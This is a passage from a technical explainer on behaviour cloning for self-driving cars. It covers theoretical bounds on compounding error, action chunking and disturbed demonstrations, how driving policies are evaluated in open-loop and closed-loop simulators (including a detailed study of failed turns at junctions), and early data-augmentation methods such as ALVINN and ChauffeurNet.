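with a probability of at least 1 − δ. R is the largest total cost that a drive can have, and |Π| is the number of different policies the network can represent. T doesn't appear. If the only cost is 1 for failing to arrive safely, R is 1 however long the drive is. If every step can cost 1, R equals T and the bound grows linearly.

Foster and colleagues get this result by considering whole drives. Let p be the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a drive. This probability is the same whichever of them is driving, because both would be in the same situations until the first disagreement. The extra cost is at most Rp.

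In the worked example, p is 9.5% if mistakes are independent, and R is 100, so the extra cost is at most 9.5, only slightly less than the 10 from the quadratic bound. The results differ more for longer drives because the quadratic bound holds e fixed as T grows, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. If mistakes are evenly spread, e has to halve when T doubles to keep p the same. Under their conditions, this is possible because longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from.

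One demanding condition is that some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the expert exactly. This fails if the human driver saw something that the cameras didn't record, as with the pedestrian hidden behind the van. If even the best available policy differs from the expert at a rate of e₀ per step, the extra cost can include a term of size RTe₀, which is again quadratic in T when R = T. Foster and colleagues show that the log loss avoids this only under a stricter measure of how well the best policy matches the expert.

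Human drivers also vary, as in the example of the crate. When the expert acts at random and every step is scored, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T². Querying the expert doesn't remove this worst case either.

Developers also can't use the formula to certify a real network. KE:SAI's driving network has 68 million weights. If each takes 16 bits, a crude count puts ln|Π| at about 750 million, so the bound falls below R only after about 6 billion demonstrations. KE:SAI's 1,800 hours of driving would make only 648,000 ten-second demonstrations. Finer measures of a network's complexity exist, but the gap is a reason to read the theorem as a statement about scaling.

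Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with it. They gave each policy the same network design as its expert, so that an exact match was possible. When they lengthened a simulated walking task and an Atari game from 50 to 500 steps, performance relative to the expert stayed about the same or improved. They also built a toy driving task in which a car moves forward one cell at a time, staying in its lane or shifting left or right, until it hits an obstacle or the drive ends. Performance on this task fell slightly as drives got longer, which the researchers attribute to longer drives requiring a more complex policy. However, the car had only three actions, and nothing else on the road reacted to it.

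Foster and colleagues also found cases where querying the expert helps a lot. In one, the expert's first action is very hard to predict, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. DAgger learns the correction after a few drives, while cloning has to learn the complicated first action. They call this example somewhat contrived, but lane keeping may be somewhat similar, because a driver's exact position in the lane is hard to predict but steering back from the edge is simple.

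### Continuous steering

All of these results count a decision as either right or wrong. That works for choosing among three lanes but not for setting a steering angle. If the expert steers 2.00 degrees and the policy steers 2.01, the difference counts as an error. Continuous outputs almost never match exactly, so e is close to 1 and T²e is useless as a bound.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for a simple class of functions, the learner's distance from the expert shrinks in proportion to 1/n while its rate of exact disagreement stays at 1. For steering, the important things are the size of each error and whether the car's later motion makes the deviation grow or shrink.

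A one-line model shows how much depends on this. Let x be the car's sideways distance from where the expert would be, and suppose the policy's imprecision adds 1 centimetre at every step, always in the same direction:

x(next) = a·x + 1 cm

The factor a combines the car's motion with the policy's reaction to being off course.

| a | Policy's reaction | Offset after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
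| 0.95 | Steers back a little | 20 cm |
| 1.00 | Ignores the offset | 1 m |
| 1.05 | Steers further away | 26 m |

With a = 0.95, the offset never exceeds 20 centimetres, however long the drive, so even an imperfect policy can keep a car in its lane for hours. The other two policies could have the same error on the recordings. If the recorded driver stayed in the centre, x was 0 in every frame, and the data contain no information about how to react to any other offset.

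Simchowitz and colleagues prove that such growth can be unavoidable even in systems where deviations die out exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert steers. They consider "simple" policies, which react smoothly, use only the current state, and add the same kind of randomness everywhere, if any. For any training method that produces simple policies from demonstrations alone, there is a system in which the error in use, until it reaches a ceiling, is at least about 1.05^T times the error achievable on the expert's data (131 times for T = 100).

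The proof uses pairs of systems in which the expert's recordings look identical, so the learner can't tell which system it is in. A reaction that stabilizes one system destabilizes the other. Taking no action would be safe in both, but then the policy would no longer be copying the expert. Any simple policy that copies the expert closely therefore reacts wrongly in at least one of the two systems.

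When the researchers simulated their construction, the error in use rose during training while the validation loss fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy. A developer who chose the version with the lowest validation loss would have ended up with a poor policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for the case where deviations don't die out without steering. The factor can then be 2^T, up to a ceiling, for any training method and any kind of policy, as long as the policy learns only from the expert's demonstrations.

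These theorems prove that bad systems exist, but a car may not be one of them. If a car at 30 km/h points 1 degree away from the lane's direction and holds its heading, it moves sideways by about 15 centimetres a second. This deviation doesn't shrink, so the car isn't stable in the sense of the 1.05^T theorem. But the deviation grows only in proportion to time, and would reach about 1.5 metres after ten seconds. Exponential growth would have to come from the policy's own reactions, as in the last row of the table.

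Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert steers back from deviations and the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path. If the training error is also small enough, the total error grows at most linearly with T, apart from factors that depend on the system. Ordinary driving probably gives some of this spread, because people wander by a few centimetres within the lane, but it contains few examples of a car half a metre over the line.

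Dividing steering into tokens makes exact matches possible again, but Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the resulting rounding error can compound exponentially. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) tries to control that error.

### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot policies use action chunking, which means they output a sequence of actions and carry out several of them before using a new observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes the usual argument for this, which is that making fewer decisions shortens the effective horizon, so errors compound less.

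The quadratic bound only weakly supports that argument. With ten actions per decision, T falls from 100 to 10, but e may rise from 0.001 to 0.01 because any of the ten actions can be wrong. The bound is then 10² × 0.01 = 1 lost decision, or ten steps, the same as before.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a different explanation based on stability. Suppose deviations shrink by 5% per step when the policy doesn't react, but double each time a flawed policy reacts. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows exponentially. If it reacts only every 14 steps, the deviation shrinks to 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49 of its size between reactions, which is just enough to cancel the doubling.

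In the theorem, the policy's error in use is at most a constant times its error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on T. The chunks of actions have to be long enough, but the required length grows only with the logarithm of the system's stability constants. The policy must also carry out each chunk, because predicting 14 actions and then replanning after the first doesn't give the same protection.

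The theorem applies only to systems in which deviations die out without feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking was disastrous for a simulated running robot that lacked this property. A car steered by a fixed sequence of wheel angles also lacks it, because a heading error persists.

Waypoints can bring a car closer to the theorem's conditions, because a separate controller keeps pulling the car towards the planned positions. If those positions are fixed to the road, the controller removes an earlier offset. But driving policies often measure them from the car's current position, in which case a car that starts 20 centimetres too far left follows the whole plan 20 centimetres too far left.

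The bound on a copying policy's error also depends on the controller's settings. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed robots whose controller pulls them toward a target, harder the further away they are, and damps their motion. The bound was tightest for a soft pull with strong damping and loosest for a stiff pull with weak damping. Ranking two settings by validation loss alone can therefore put them in the wrong order.

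Researchers still disagree about why chunking works. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) compared chunking with "delayed" policies, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an older state. The delayed policies performed about as well, so a shorter horizon can't explain chunking's benefit. The paper proves that predicting actions from past states reduces compounding errors as much as chunking does. Both methods delay the policy's reaction to its latest error, which fits the idea that errors compound because the policy reacts to them in harmful ways.

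At ten decisions a second, a chunk of 14 actions lasts 1.4 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels almost 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out just after the chunk begins, the policy won't react until the chunk ends, so the car needs another way to interrupt it.

### Disturbing the expert on purpose

For systems that aren't stable by themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend using a program during demonstrations to add a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions before carrying it out. The disturbance pushes the car slightly off course, and the expert's next actions show how to get back.

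The recorded target is the action the expert intended, without the disturbance, so that the policy doesn't learn to copy the disturbance. In a test on the simulated running robot, training on the intended actions improved performance, while training on the disturbed ones severely degraded it.

About half the drives in the theorem are undisturbed, because disturbed drives alone cover too little of the expert's normal path, which adds an error that more data can't remove. With the mixture, the total error when the policy drives is at most proportional to T times the training error, as long as the expert recovers from small disturbances and both the expert and the system respond smoothly. This bound grows linearly with T instead of exponentially, and nobody has to query the expert about the policy's own mistakes.

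In simulation, training on disturbed demonstrations did about as well as DAgger on the running robot. On a humanoid robot, the iterative methods sometimes did worse, partly because the early policies performed so poorly that the situations they reached weren't useful to learn from. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much repeatedly querying the expert would improve on disturbed demonstrations alone.

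Random jerks of the steering wheel are acceptable in a simulator or on a test track but not in traffic. A human expert also needs time to notice a disturbance, so the action recorded at that moment may not yet be a correction. A program acting as the expert doesn't have this delay. Pomerleau's shifted camera images for ALVINN were an early way to get similar examples without disturbing the vehicle.

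More recent measurements suggest that ordinary demonstrations rarely teach recovery. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduced action errors into robot policies from individual states and tracked the results. The error clearly faded in few states, and among the states that gave a conclusive result, it commonly grew. The measured growth rate depended on the length of observation, because an error grows quickly at first and then levels off. The paper recommends training policies explicitly on deviations they have to recover from.

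### Collisions and other road users

In lane keeping, an engineer may be able to measure a factor like *a* and check that it is below 1. The calculation is different when a pedestrian is in the road, because whether a mistake can be corrected depends on when it happens.

In the earlier example, a person stands 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 km/h. If the car brakes at once, at the rate used there, it stops 6.3 metres short of the person, a distance it would cover in about 0.76 seconds at its original speed. The policy can therefore fail to brake for seven decisions in a row, and an expert who takes over can still stop in time. After the eighth, the car will hit the person unless the expert brakes harder or swerves. The harm from each wrong decision is almost zero for the first seven, then jumps to that of a collision.

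DAgger's u is the most harm a single mistake can do in any situation the policy reaches, so a few dangerous moments can make it large even when nearly every other mistake in the drive is harmless. A developer learns more by estimating the harm separately for each situation. In a simulator, the developer can let the policy make one decision, give control to an expert program, and compare the result with a run in which the expert drove throughout.

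All these theorems limit the total cost of a step or of a drive, so a collision can count the same as ten seconds outside the lane. If a collision costs 1 and everything else costs 0, Foster and colleagues' argument shows that the collision probability is at most p, the chance of any disagreement with the expert. In the worked example, p was 9.5% per ten seconds, which is far too pessimistic as an estimate of collision risk because most disagreements have no serious consequences.

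Other road users make the assumptions even less realistic. Simchowitz et al. and Zhang et al. describe the world with a fixed rule that gives the next state from the current state and action, and smoothness is an important condition in several of their results. Traffic often isn't smooth. If a car hesitates for 0.3 seconds at a merge, the driver behind may decide to go first instead of yielding, so a tiny difference in timing leads to two quite different situations, with nothing to make them converge again.

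The cameras also don't capture the driver's intention, so two situations that look identical to the policy can develop differently. Rajaraman et al. and Foster et al. allow for chance in what happens next, but they assume the learner sees the full state that the expert's decision depends on, which a driving policy often doesn't.

Other road users can also make a policy's errors less harmful. If a car drifts towards the next lane, the driver there may brake or move over, and the deviation ends without harm. The demonstrations contain few examples of this, because the recorded experts seldom drifted. How fast a policy's errors grow in traffic therefore depends partly on how considerate the people around it are, and none of these theorems includes a term for that.

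## Testing a driving policy on recorded data and in simulation

The bounds on compounding error don't give a usable failure rate for a particular car in traffic, so developers have to measure how a policy drives. The cheapest tests use recordings and give the same result every time. Simulators can run the policy in closed loop, and road tests add real streets and people.

### Distance from the recorded path

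In the simplest test, the policy plans a path from recorded sensor data, and a program measures how far the planned positions are from those the human driver reached. The average displacement error is

ADE = (1/N) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖

where p̂ᵢ is the i-th of N planned positions and pᵢ is where the recorded car was at that time. The final displacement error uses only the last position. Both measures catch gross faults, such as a policy that doesn't follow a bend.

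A policy can also do well on this test by extending the car's current motion, without using any information about the road. In 2024, Zhiqi Li and colleagues matched the best published results on nuScenes with a small network that received only the car's speed and acceleration, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

In *nuPlan*, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) had already called distance-based scores unsuitable for judging long-term planning and announced a closed-loop simulator with reactive traffic. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the method that ranked first in open loop did poorly in closed loop.

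Displacement error is also only weakly related to driving performance in newer policies. Wang and colleagues compared seven published methods that had both a displacement error and a closed-loop score in CARLA. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the highest score. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a higher score, but the values in their table give about −0.14. Seven methods are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but developers can't choose a policy by its displacement error.

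One reason is that a plan can be close to the human path and still be hard for a car to follow. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) found that 44% of the waypoints planned by a policy called VaVAM exceeded a limit on acceleration, jerk or turning. They smoothed the middle of each plan without moving its endpoint. This changed the average displacement error by 3 centimetres, but raised the policy's score in a closed-loop simulator from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. Part of the gain came from comfort, which counts towards that score. In another simulator, which doesn't score comfort, the policy still improved from 11.0 to 24.5. Before the smoothing, VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 metres away) than in completed drives (2.0 metres).

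### Rule-based scores for a short plan

NAVSIM replaces distance from the human path with rules. The policy plans four seconds of driving from one recorded moment, and a program carries out the whole plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12

NC measures whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays in the drivable area. A serious violation of either sets the score to zero. TTC rewards keeping a safe time to collision, C rewards comfort, and EP rewards progress along the route.

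A plan can now pass the crate from the earlier example on either side and still earn full marks, but it earns none if it hits the crate. Driving slowly lowers the score only a little. A plan that makes half the possible progress and is otherwise perfect scores (5 + 2 + 2.5)/12, or 0.79.

The second version of NAVSIM adds rules on lane keeping, driving direction and traffic lights, but doesn't penalize a violation if the human driver committed it too. The policy must also produce a second plan, using an image rendered in advance from a viewpoint near where the human driver was four seconds later. Yang and colleagues classify the first version as open-loop testing with simulation-based scores, and the second as closer to closed-loop testing. Neither version gives the policy the view that would have resulted from its own plan.

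NAVSIM is still an improvement on measuring distance. For eight methods, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM score and the driving score on the CARLA benchmark Bench2Drive. Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, and the collision score only 0.45. The collision scores were all between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so they barely distinguished the methods.

One method, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, despite the best collision and drivable-area scores. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower Bench2Drive rank to penalties for slow driving. This explanation is doubtful because the version of the Bench2Drive score they used reports slow driving separately. The correlation is also based on only eight methods, whose training data may have differed between the two benchmarks.

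*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of policies trained in open loop. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the simulated drive lasted longer than the path the policy had planned. Correcting for differences between simulated and recorded images recovered much of the lost planning accuracy, but didn't prevent failures in closed loop.

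### Closed loop with simplified scenes

A closed-loop simulator carries out a small part of the policy's plan, updates the scene and gets a new plan from the policy. This shows whether the policy can recover from its own errors and deal with drivers who react to it. nuPlan's simulator is deliberately lightweight. CARLA uses a game engine to draw the camera images, so developers can choose the streets, weather and accidents.

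Bench2Drive starts with the percentage of the route a policy completes, then multiplies it by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A policy that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. Anyone judging safety also needs the number of collisions.

A benchmark with a few scripted events lets developers tune a policy to those events. Game-engine images also leave out much of the detail of real streets, and simulated drivers follow rules that the simulator's developers chose. A good result on Bench2Drive therefore shows that a policy can handle simulated interactions, but it is only weak evidence of how the policy would handle real camera images and real drivers.

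### Closed loop in reconstructed streets

Newer simulators rebuild a street from a recorded drive. Most use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a huge number of small, partly transparent coloured blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, and can then draw the street from nearby positions the recording car never occupied. *Instant NuRec* (2026) describes a network that builds such a scene in one pass, using at most a thousandth of the computation needed to adjust the blobs separately for each scene.

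Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, used three of these simulators, in the following versions:

| Simulator | Test drives | Other traffic | Treatment of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HUGSIM | 436, up to 100 seconds each | Scripted vehicles in 81% of drives | A collision ends the drive, as does straying more than 10 metres from the route |
| AlpaSim | 433, 20 seconds each | Repeats the recording | An at-fault collision, leaving the road or straying 4 metres from the route scores zero |
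| Odyssey | 100, up to 100 seconds each | Repeats the recording | Collisions don't end the drive |

If none of those failures occurs in AlpaSim, the score depends only on progress. A policy that covers 60% of the distance the human drove scores 0.75, and one that covers 80% gets the full score.

NavSafe-∞ focuses on dangerous events and has 280 scenarios of 28 types. According to *AutoAgent0* (2026), each scenario begins with two seconds of the recorded drive, and then the policy takes over in traffic that partly reacts to it. Gao and colleagues cite NavSafe-∞'s result that the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81%.

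Simulations built from reconstructed streets give the policy realistic images of what the car's cameras would record after it makes a mistake, at least near the recorded path. They can't show how the people in the recording would have reacted if the car had driven differently.

### Supervised tests on the road

In a supervised road test, the policy drives a real car and a trained person takes over if necessary. No other test has real sensor noise, real tyres on a wet road, and pedestrians who respond to the car.

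When a human supervisor takes over, they may prevent an accident, but then nobody can tell whether the policy would have braked half a second later. The number of interventions also depends on the supervisor, since a cautious one takes over more often than a relaxed one with the same software. The Tempe crash showed that a supervisor may also fail to intervene when needed.

Dangerous moments are also rare and hard to repeat. If a test car passes 300 pedestrians who step out from between parked cars and needs no intervention, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100 by the 3/n rule. Most test programmes probably take a long time to encounter that many.

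A road test can, however, help check a simulator. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a design in which a steering network of the type NVIDIA built in 2016 drives a real street at 20 km/h, past parked cars and through three bends. The same network then drives two simulated copies of the street, one with CARLA's graphics and one with images reconstructed from the recording. If its path in a copy differs from its path on the real street by more than repeated real runs differ from one another, developers have reason to distrust that copy.

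### The LaWanle study

In November 2026, Gao and colleagues published the most detailed comparison so far of open-loop and closed-loop testing on a single manoeuvre. Their benchmark, LaWanle, covers ordinary left and right turns of about 90 degrees at crossroads and T-junctions.

The open-loop part used 2,406 NAVSIM samples in which the human driver turned at least 30 degrees within four seconds. To succeed, a plan had to turn at least half as far as the driver in the same direction, without breaking NAVSIM's rules on collisions, drivable area, driving direction or traffic lights. The four released policies with NAVSIM results succeeded in 86–95% of cases.

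The closed-loop part has 269 turns: 99 from HUGSIM, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. A policy fails a turn if it causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count, so this rule is more lenient than the one for NAVSIM. These are the percentages of turns passed:

| Policy | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
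| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Adapted openpilot | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replayed human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The six released policies, which exclude the adapted openpilot, passed 36% on average. The four with NAVSIM turn results also average 36%, so the lack of such results for UniAD and Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't explain the gap. DrivoR, the planner from *Driving on Registers*, scored 93.7 overall on NAVSIM, less than a point below the human driver.

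NAVSIM's turns are easier because about half the samples begin with the car already turning, and every policy continues the turn. In the others, driving straight for four seconds rarely takes the car off the road, so a plan that misses the turn can score almost as well as one that makes it.

The last row of the table is a replay of the recorded human drive, judged by the same rule. It shows that the turns are possible and the rule is mostly fair. On Odyssey, the replay fails when a corner of the car crosses the edge of the mapped road surface, and it never crosses by more than 78 centimetres. On HUGSIM, the replay collides with vehicles that the simulator added and the human never saw. A person driving in the simulator could have avoided some of them, so the replay doesn't fully measure human ability.

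Traffic caused few of the failures. On each simulator, about a tenth of the failed turns ended in an at-fault collision with another vehicle, while 38–48% ended with the car leaving the road. DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the adapted openpilot completed 87–91% of equally long straight stretches on Odyssey.

### Nearly identical approaches and different outcomes

Gao and colleagues started each HUGSIM turn in eight ways to find out where turns go wrong. The first start was 25 metres before the junction. Six others varied that start by moving the car half a metre left or right, turning its heading 3 degrees left or right, or raising or lowering its speed by 1 m/s. The last start was 40 metres before the junction.

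Most policies had mixed results on 23–41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. Ten metres before the junction, the car's heading was within 2 degrees of that in the successful runs for four in five starts, and two in five of those still failed. When a failed run was paired with a successful run of the same turn, the failed run had the larger heading error in about half the pairs before the junction and in 82% of pairs five metres past the junction entry.

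For each policy, they then chose turns it normally passed and rotated the car 4 degrees on the spot at the junction entry. When the car was rotated towards the inside of the bend, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and the adapted openpilot failed 5 of 27. WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44 when the car was rotated towards the outside. None of the three failed a turn when the car was rotated the other way.

As a control, the researchers moved the car sideways by 5 centimetres, which caused only 1 failure in 176 runs. This control rules out the interruption itself as the cause. It doesn't show that heading errors matter more than position errors in general, because a 4-degree heading error moves a car sideways by 70 centimetres over the next 10 metres. WA-JEPA's result also didn't support the researchers' preregistered prediction about rotation towards the inside.

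The opposite experiment used failed turns and rotated each new plan to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human path. The median correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. The control rotated each plan by the same angle in a random direction.

| Failed turns | Completed with correction | Completed with random direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| garage, AlpaSim | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
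| Adapted openpilot, AlpaSim | 9 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Three policies, Odyssey | 20 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

This is the strongest evidence in the study because the control used random rotations, which would also have rescued many turns if any small disturbance had helped. Correcting the car's sideways position as well didn't rescue any more turns overall. In all the Odyssey turns, the car ran wide, so the correction may not work for other kinds of failure. It also can't fix the problem in a real car, because it requires the path a human would have taken.

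### Where compounding error fits

Garage plans worse from states it has reached by itself, and this part of the result matches the usual account of compounding error. The point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a one-metre-wide corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames inside junctions along the recorded human drive, and in 12% when garage was driving.

But the failures began in familiar-looking states, when the policy corrected too little for a heading error of a few degrees. This differs from the usual account, in which the car also drifts into ever less familiar situations. The policies removed most of the heading and speed errors they were given before the junction. In failed turns, the car was typically within about half a metre of the human path when the policy made its first bad plan, closer than in many successful turns.

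In the one-line model from the previous section, the factor *a* would be safely below 1 on a straight road and too high in a junction. Gao and colleagues don't know why the correction is too small there. Giving the turn command earlier fixed almost no failed turns, and replanning more often or supplying more accurate route points did little or no better than the controls. The effect of entering the junction too fast is still unknown.

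WA-JEPA often failed by driving straight on, and switching its command from left to right at T-junctions moved the end of its plan by less than a degree. In its training data, the images and the car's past motion nearly always showed which way the driver would turn, so the model could learn to predict the turn without using the command.

DrivoR used the command mainly at low speed. In NAVSIM's samples, the driver has already slowed down for the turn, but DrivoR was travelling at about 31 km/h when it reached the HUGSIM junctions where it missed the turn. When the researchers gave DrivoR a false speed reading of 7 km/h, it turned in 63 of 110 cases it had previously missed, and completed 33 of those turns.

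### Training a policy to turn

Gao and colleagues also trained a policy to see what improves turning. They used the adapted version of openpilot from *Lao Siji*. The original openpilot model keeps a car in its lane and was not designed to turn at junctions. The researchers left the model's vision network unchanged and trained 5% of the weights.

The original model passed 19% of the AlpaSim turns. After training on recorded human drives, it passed 51%. Further training with DAgger in AlpaSim, using a path back to the human driver's line as the label, raised the pass rate to 76%.

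The improvement carried over to simulators in which the policy hadn't trained. The pass rate rose from 11% for the original model to 56% for the final one on Odyssey, and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM. Leaving out the examples from the policy's own driving reduced the pass rate by 9–15 percentage points on each simulator.

The developers had used the 433 AlpaSim test drives to choose their training recipe, which may have favoured the policy in that test. On Odyssey, much of the policy's lead came from reaching junctions that other policies never got to, and it ranked fifth on the 46 turns that every policy reached.

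Next, the researchers tried to repair the small errors directly. They pushed the car off its line near junctions, labelled the way back, and trained the policy further on these recovery examples. The retrained policy passed 23 of the 27 AlpaSim turns in which they pushed the car, compared with 14 for a control that trained equally long without new data. But it did no better than the control on ordinary turns in any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower.

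The policy had learned another shortcut, which was to follow the supplied route more closely, because in the recovery examples that route led accurately back to the lane. On Odyssey, the supplied route often lies outside the lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the policy had driven cleanly before this training, it now completed 2 with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

Shifting the route at random during training reduced this dependence. Two policies trained this way had pass rates on Odyssey turns 8 and 9 percentage points higher than the versions they started from. But a control trained for equally long without any new data achieved most of the same gain, so most of the improvement came from longer training rather than from the random shifts.

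### Faults in the simulated world

Reconstructed images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Other vehicles cause the same problem when they move differently from the recording, because the cameras may have seen only one side of them. *RECAST* (2026) describes a method that generates a complete vehicle from a single recorded view. The method reduced a standard measure of the difference from real images by 13%, from 129 to 112, which is still high.

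Gao and colleagues checked whether rendering faults explained the failed turns. At recorded positions, garage planned badly in 4 of 182 real frames and 5 of 182 rendered ones. Poor rendering is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of garage's failed turns, but the comparison can't cover positions away from the recording, where no real image exists.

Simulated traffic that repeats a recording can make good driving look bad. If the policy stops for a junction and sets off later than the human did, the car behind may drive into it, because that car is repeating its recorded motion. A policy that cuts in closely may also appear safe because the other driver doesn't brake or swerve. HUGSIM avoids some of these errors with scripted vehicles, but in a quarter of its drives one of them is scripted to try to hit the policy's car.

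Some failures, such as running red lights, hardly affect the scores. AlpaSim has mapped traffic lights in only 10 of its 433 drives. On Odyssey, the policies Gao and colleagues checked for this failure ran between 32% and 59% of the red lights they met.

Policies also do best in the simulator their developers used. Developers had trained five of the seven policies, or reported results for them, on one of the simulators. These five passed an average of 64% of turns on that simulator and 36% on the other two. Some of the gap may come from camera positions, because AlpaSim and Odyssey can't fully reproduce every policy's training views. For example, one of UniAD's rear views on Odyssey was up to 62% black.

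Even the controller that turns plans into steering affects the result. When the researchers replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, the adapted openpilot completed only 6 of 12 turns that it had driven without a fault. They also corrected programming errors, including one in HUGSIM's controller and one in AlpaSim's scoring.

### Signs of an uninformative score

A reader should first check whether the test ran in closed loop and for how long. A test that ends after four seconds provides almost no information about how well the policy recovers from mistakes.

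A high score also means little if a policy without live cameras does nearly as well. Löwens and colleagues tested such a planner on HUGSIM's nuScenes streets, in drives of up to 56 seconds. It scored 32.2%, compared with 36.4% for the version with cameras, so the test can't show much about how a policy responds to other road users.

The score of a replayed human drive is another useful check. On HUGSIM, the replay scores 0.88 in drives without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in drives with them, so a policy's overall score depends heavily on how well it avoids scripted traffic. On NAVSIM, the leading policies are already close to the human score, so further gains of a point or two are weak evidence that one policy drives better than another.

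A single average score can be misleading. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage passes 51%. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a new way of choosing among candidate plans raised Alpamayo 1.5's mean score in AlpaSim, but collisions became slightly more frequent. A useful report lists collisions, road departures and success on each manoeuvre separately.

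A reported score may reflect more than the learned policy. *Lao Siji*'s policy scores 0.908 on AlpaSim when a rule-based program sets its speed. Without that program it scores 0.785, about the same as garage's 0.774. A car can legitimately use such rules, but the improvement they bring shouldn't be counted as something the policy learned from human driving.

Finally, a test may include too few drives to show whether a small difference between policies is real. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway roadworks, compared two planners on 85 simulated routes and does not rank them; their scores from a single run were 0.65 and 0.63. HUGSIM's 99 turns come from only 22 places. In the LaWanle study, only 4 of the 21 pairs of policies differed on HUGSIM by more than chance could explain.

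## Correcting a policy beyond the recorded demonstrations

A cloned policy can fail because its training data don't cover the current situation, or because its loss doesn't measure what matters there. Suppose a car drifts half a metre over the lane line and stays there. If the recorded drivers never crossed the line, the policy has no example of how to get back. Developers can fix this by adding training examples in which the car is over the line, each with a target that leads back into the lane.

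Suppose the car passes a parked van 20 centimetres closer than the recorded driver did and scrapes its mirror. The recordings may already contain thousands of parked vans, so adding more won't help much. An imitation loss penalises a 20-centimetre deviation equally whether it is towards the van or away from it. Correcting this failure calls for a different objective, such as a penalty for contact.

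To choose a repair for a failure, a developer can ask an expert what to do in the states just before it. If the policy's output is far from the expert's answer and the recordings contain few similar states, the policy probably needs training on new states. If the output is close to the expert's answer and the car still hits something, the policy needs a new objective. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, also treats how a training program generates states and what objective it uses as separate choices.

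### Shifting the recorded car

The oldest way to get new states is to edit the demonstrations. Pomerleau did this for ALVINN with sideways-shifted copies of each camera image. For NVIDIA's 2016 network, Bojarski and colleagues mounted three cameras behind the windscreen and proceeded as follows:

1. Record the road with all three cameras while a person drives.
2. Treat the left camera's image as the view from a car that is too far left, and the right camera's image as the view from one that is too far right.
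3. Pair each image with a steering command that would bring the car back to the middle of the lane.
4. Produce other offsets and angles by warping the image from the nearest camera.

*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) reports that the engineers had earlier trained a network to identify which of three cameras on the bonnet had taken a picture, a basic test of whether the car's offset can be detected from an image. Warping images works for flat ground but distorts anything above the road surface, such as cars and poles. The method therefore suits lane keeping better than driving close to other vehicles.

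At Waymo, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, avoided the distortion by giving their network an overhead drawing of the scene, with other road users as boxes. Moving the car in a drawing distorts nothing. They had about 60 days of continuous human driving and altered some of it in these steps:

1. Take a recorded stretch of driving and keep its start and end.
2. At the midpoint, move the car by up to half a metre lengthwise and sideways, and turn it by up to 60 degrees.
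3. Fit a smooth path through the start, the new midpoint and the end.
4. Discard the path if it bends too sharply for a real car.
5. Train the network to drive from the new midpoint back to the original path, giving the example a tenth of the weight of a real one.

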